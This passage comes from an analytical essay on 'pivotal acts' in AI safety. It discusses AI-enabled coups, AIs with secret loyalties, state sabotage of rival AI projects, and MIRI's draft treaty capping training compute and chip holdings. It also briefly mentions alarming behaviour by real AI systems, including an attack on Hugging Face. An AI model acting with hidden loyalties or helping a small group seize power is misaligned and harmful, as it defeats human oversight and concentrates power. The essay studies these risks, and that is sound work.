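A commenter objected that Herd's argument contradicts itself. If the first attacker wins by stopping everyone else, then stopping everyone else can't be as hard as Herd says. If it is too hard, the attacker can't prevent others from building new AGIs and displacing it. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be hard, bloody and dangerous, and that people who put it off for those reasons may face a bloodier one later. His reply removes the contradiction, but it also makes the first owners' choice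 much less obvious, because an attempt that starts a nuclear war could be worse than accepting the risk of a few more owners.

In his preferred outcome, the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI realise how dangerous the situation is, declare a worldwide moratorium, and promise to share the AI's benefits so that other governments join. They use the AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Later they build an AI aligned with human values before someone vicious takes control. This plan has most of the features of a pivotal act, but several governments would carry it out together.

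### Using AI to seize power

A project that prepares a pivotal act also prepares for a coup, whether it means to or not. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove an old protection against people who try to seize power, which is that they need a lot of help. Soldiers and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AIs can do their work, a small group may no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

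They warn about AIs that are openly loyal to a few leaders, AIs with built-in secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A limited AI for a pivotal act would normally obey its operators and be available to nobody else, so the project would meet at least two of these conditions by design. Some of their suggested remedies would still be possible. Outsiders could audit the AI for hidden loyalties, and the project could train it to refuse orders that would help somebody take over a government. However, an order to disable every rival's computers might look very much like an order it was trained to refuse.

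In some countries, a government that took over the project would be subject to elections and courts, but other governments would find it more threatening. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will try to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance. They can sabotage its projects, at first with covert cyberattacks and eventually with strikes on its data centres. The paper treats this threat as a possible source of stability, since a state that expects sabotage has less to gain from trying. The threat could also go badly wrong if a state mistook an ordinary data centre for the start of such a bid, or noticed a real one too late.

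Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). People who want their country to race for superintelligence usually say that whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage. If that is true, racing is also dangerous, because rivals have a strong reason to attack before the race ends, and the winner may lose control of what it has built in a hurry. The argument is weaker if rivals can't tell how close the leader is, because they may then do nothing until it has won.

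These works are more about states than laboratories, and like Critch's posts they are mostly forecasts. But they suggest that his worry about alarming other people becomes more serious as AI improves. In 2022, few governments would have taken a laboratory's plan to melt chips seriously enough to attack the laboratory.

### MIRI proposes a treaty

MIRI, which did more than anyone to promote the idea of a pivotal act, now recommends that governments stop the race. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. At least one former proponent has also said that AI-enabled pivotal acts no longer look like the best path. The idea hasn't disappeared, though. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page lists a 2025 post that, judging by its title, proposes a better version of it.

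Under MIRI's draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor somewhat smaller training runs. Anyone who owned a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022) would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The coalition would also track the production and sale of new chips, and ban research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes or make the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

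The limits on chips and on training support each other. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ of the relevant operations per second, so 16 of them can do 1.6 × 10¹⁶. To reach 10²⁴ operations, they would have to run at full speed for:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62,500,000 seconds, or about two years

Someone who stayed just below the registration limit would therefore take a very long time to break the training limit. They could do it faster by secretly connecting many small groups of chips, which is one reason the coalition would need to track chips as well as inspect buildings.

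If a country pursued superintelligence despite the agreement, the draft would allow members to take "protective actions", which may include seizing its chips, sabotaging its AI projects and destroying its hardware by military force. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist, and that better training methods could make the agreement's limits less effective.

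Yudkowsky's questions to Critch also apply to MIRI's draft treaty. Somebody has to monitor the computers, and somebody has to decide how much violence to use against a country that refuses. The draft answers these questions more definitely than Critch's example did. It would also require monitoring far fewer machines, because advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers and most sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. But anyone who rejected the immune system because it would require coercion should reject the treaty for the same reason.

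Support for slowing down has also grown inside the industry. In 2026 the heads of some leading laboratories and members of their staff called for AI developers to pace their work. Governments have responded with voluntary commitments and diplomatic talks but have not agreed to a binding halt.

Critch had expected demonstrations of surprising abilities to persuade outsiders to support regulation, and these events partly support him. Alarming behaviour by real systems, including the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, gave people something more concrete to worry about than an argument. But his commenter was right that concern doesn't automatically turn into action. A laboratory that slows down alone may only lose its place to a less careful one. If a laboratory with a four-month lead pauses for six months, it will resume two months behind its nearest competitor, unless that competitor also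 pauses. Companies that call for everyone to slow down therefore can't safely do so one at a time, and a company in second place has an obvious interest in asking the leader to go first.

### Is a treaty a pivotal act?

If the treaty worked for long enough, it would fit Yudkowsky's definition, because it would prevent anyone from building a catastrophic AI and humanity's best strategy afterwards would be very different. His definition doesn't require an AI or a single actor. But he treats even a world government with a powerful monitoring regime as borderline, and a treaty that delayed superintelligence by five years and then collapsed might achieve little. Critch would presumably call a successful treaty a pivotal process. Someone disagreeing with a defender of pivotal acts remarked that such an act would just be regulation if the whole world agreed on it.

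Unlike a pivotal act performed by an AI, it doesn't require anyone to align a powerful AI. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, and if they make a mistake, other people can understand what went wrong. Governments can practise on small facilities before dealing with a large one, and they can change the limits after a few years. An AI that performs a pivotal act may have to succeed the first time with a plan that no human fully understands, so avoiding this is a very large advantage. The argument about outcome-directed planning also doesn't apply, because people do the planning.

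The treaty still concentrates power, since the coalition's leading members would decide what counts as dangerous research and when others may resume it. Several governments would share that power and have to exercise it at least partly in public, which seems much better than leaving it to one laboratory. But they could use it to protect their own companies or keep weaker countries from catching up, and those countries might have no way to stop them.

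Relying on people also means needing their agreement, which a pivotal act was supposed to avoid. An AI able to melt the world's GPUs wouldn't need agreement from China or anyone else. A treaty needs it from at least the strongest countries, and can fail through ordinary politics long before any technical limit matters. The case for the treaty therefore depends heavily on how one judges the alternatives. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can safely align an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act in the time available, even a treaty with a small chance of success may be the better option. But if Christiano is right that many moderately capable AIs can make the world safer as they go, a strict halt could also delay the systems that would help.

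Critch's concern about fear also remains, since military attacks on data centres are possible under the draft. But a country would know the rules in advance and could avoid an attack by opening its facilities to inspectors, whereas a laboratory facing a competitor's pivotal act might get no warning and have no way to comply. That reassurance depends on how well inspections work. A government that suspects its rival of hiding a data centre, and can't find out, has nearly the same reason to strike first as Herd's owners do.
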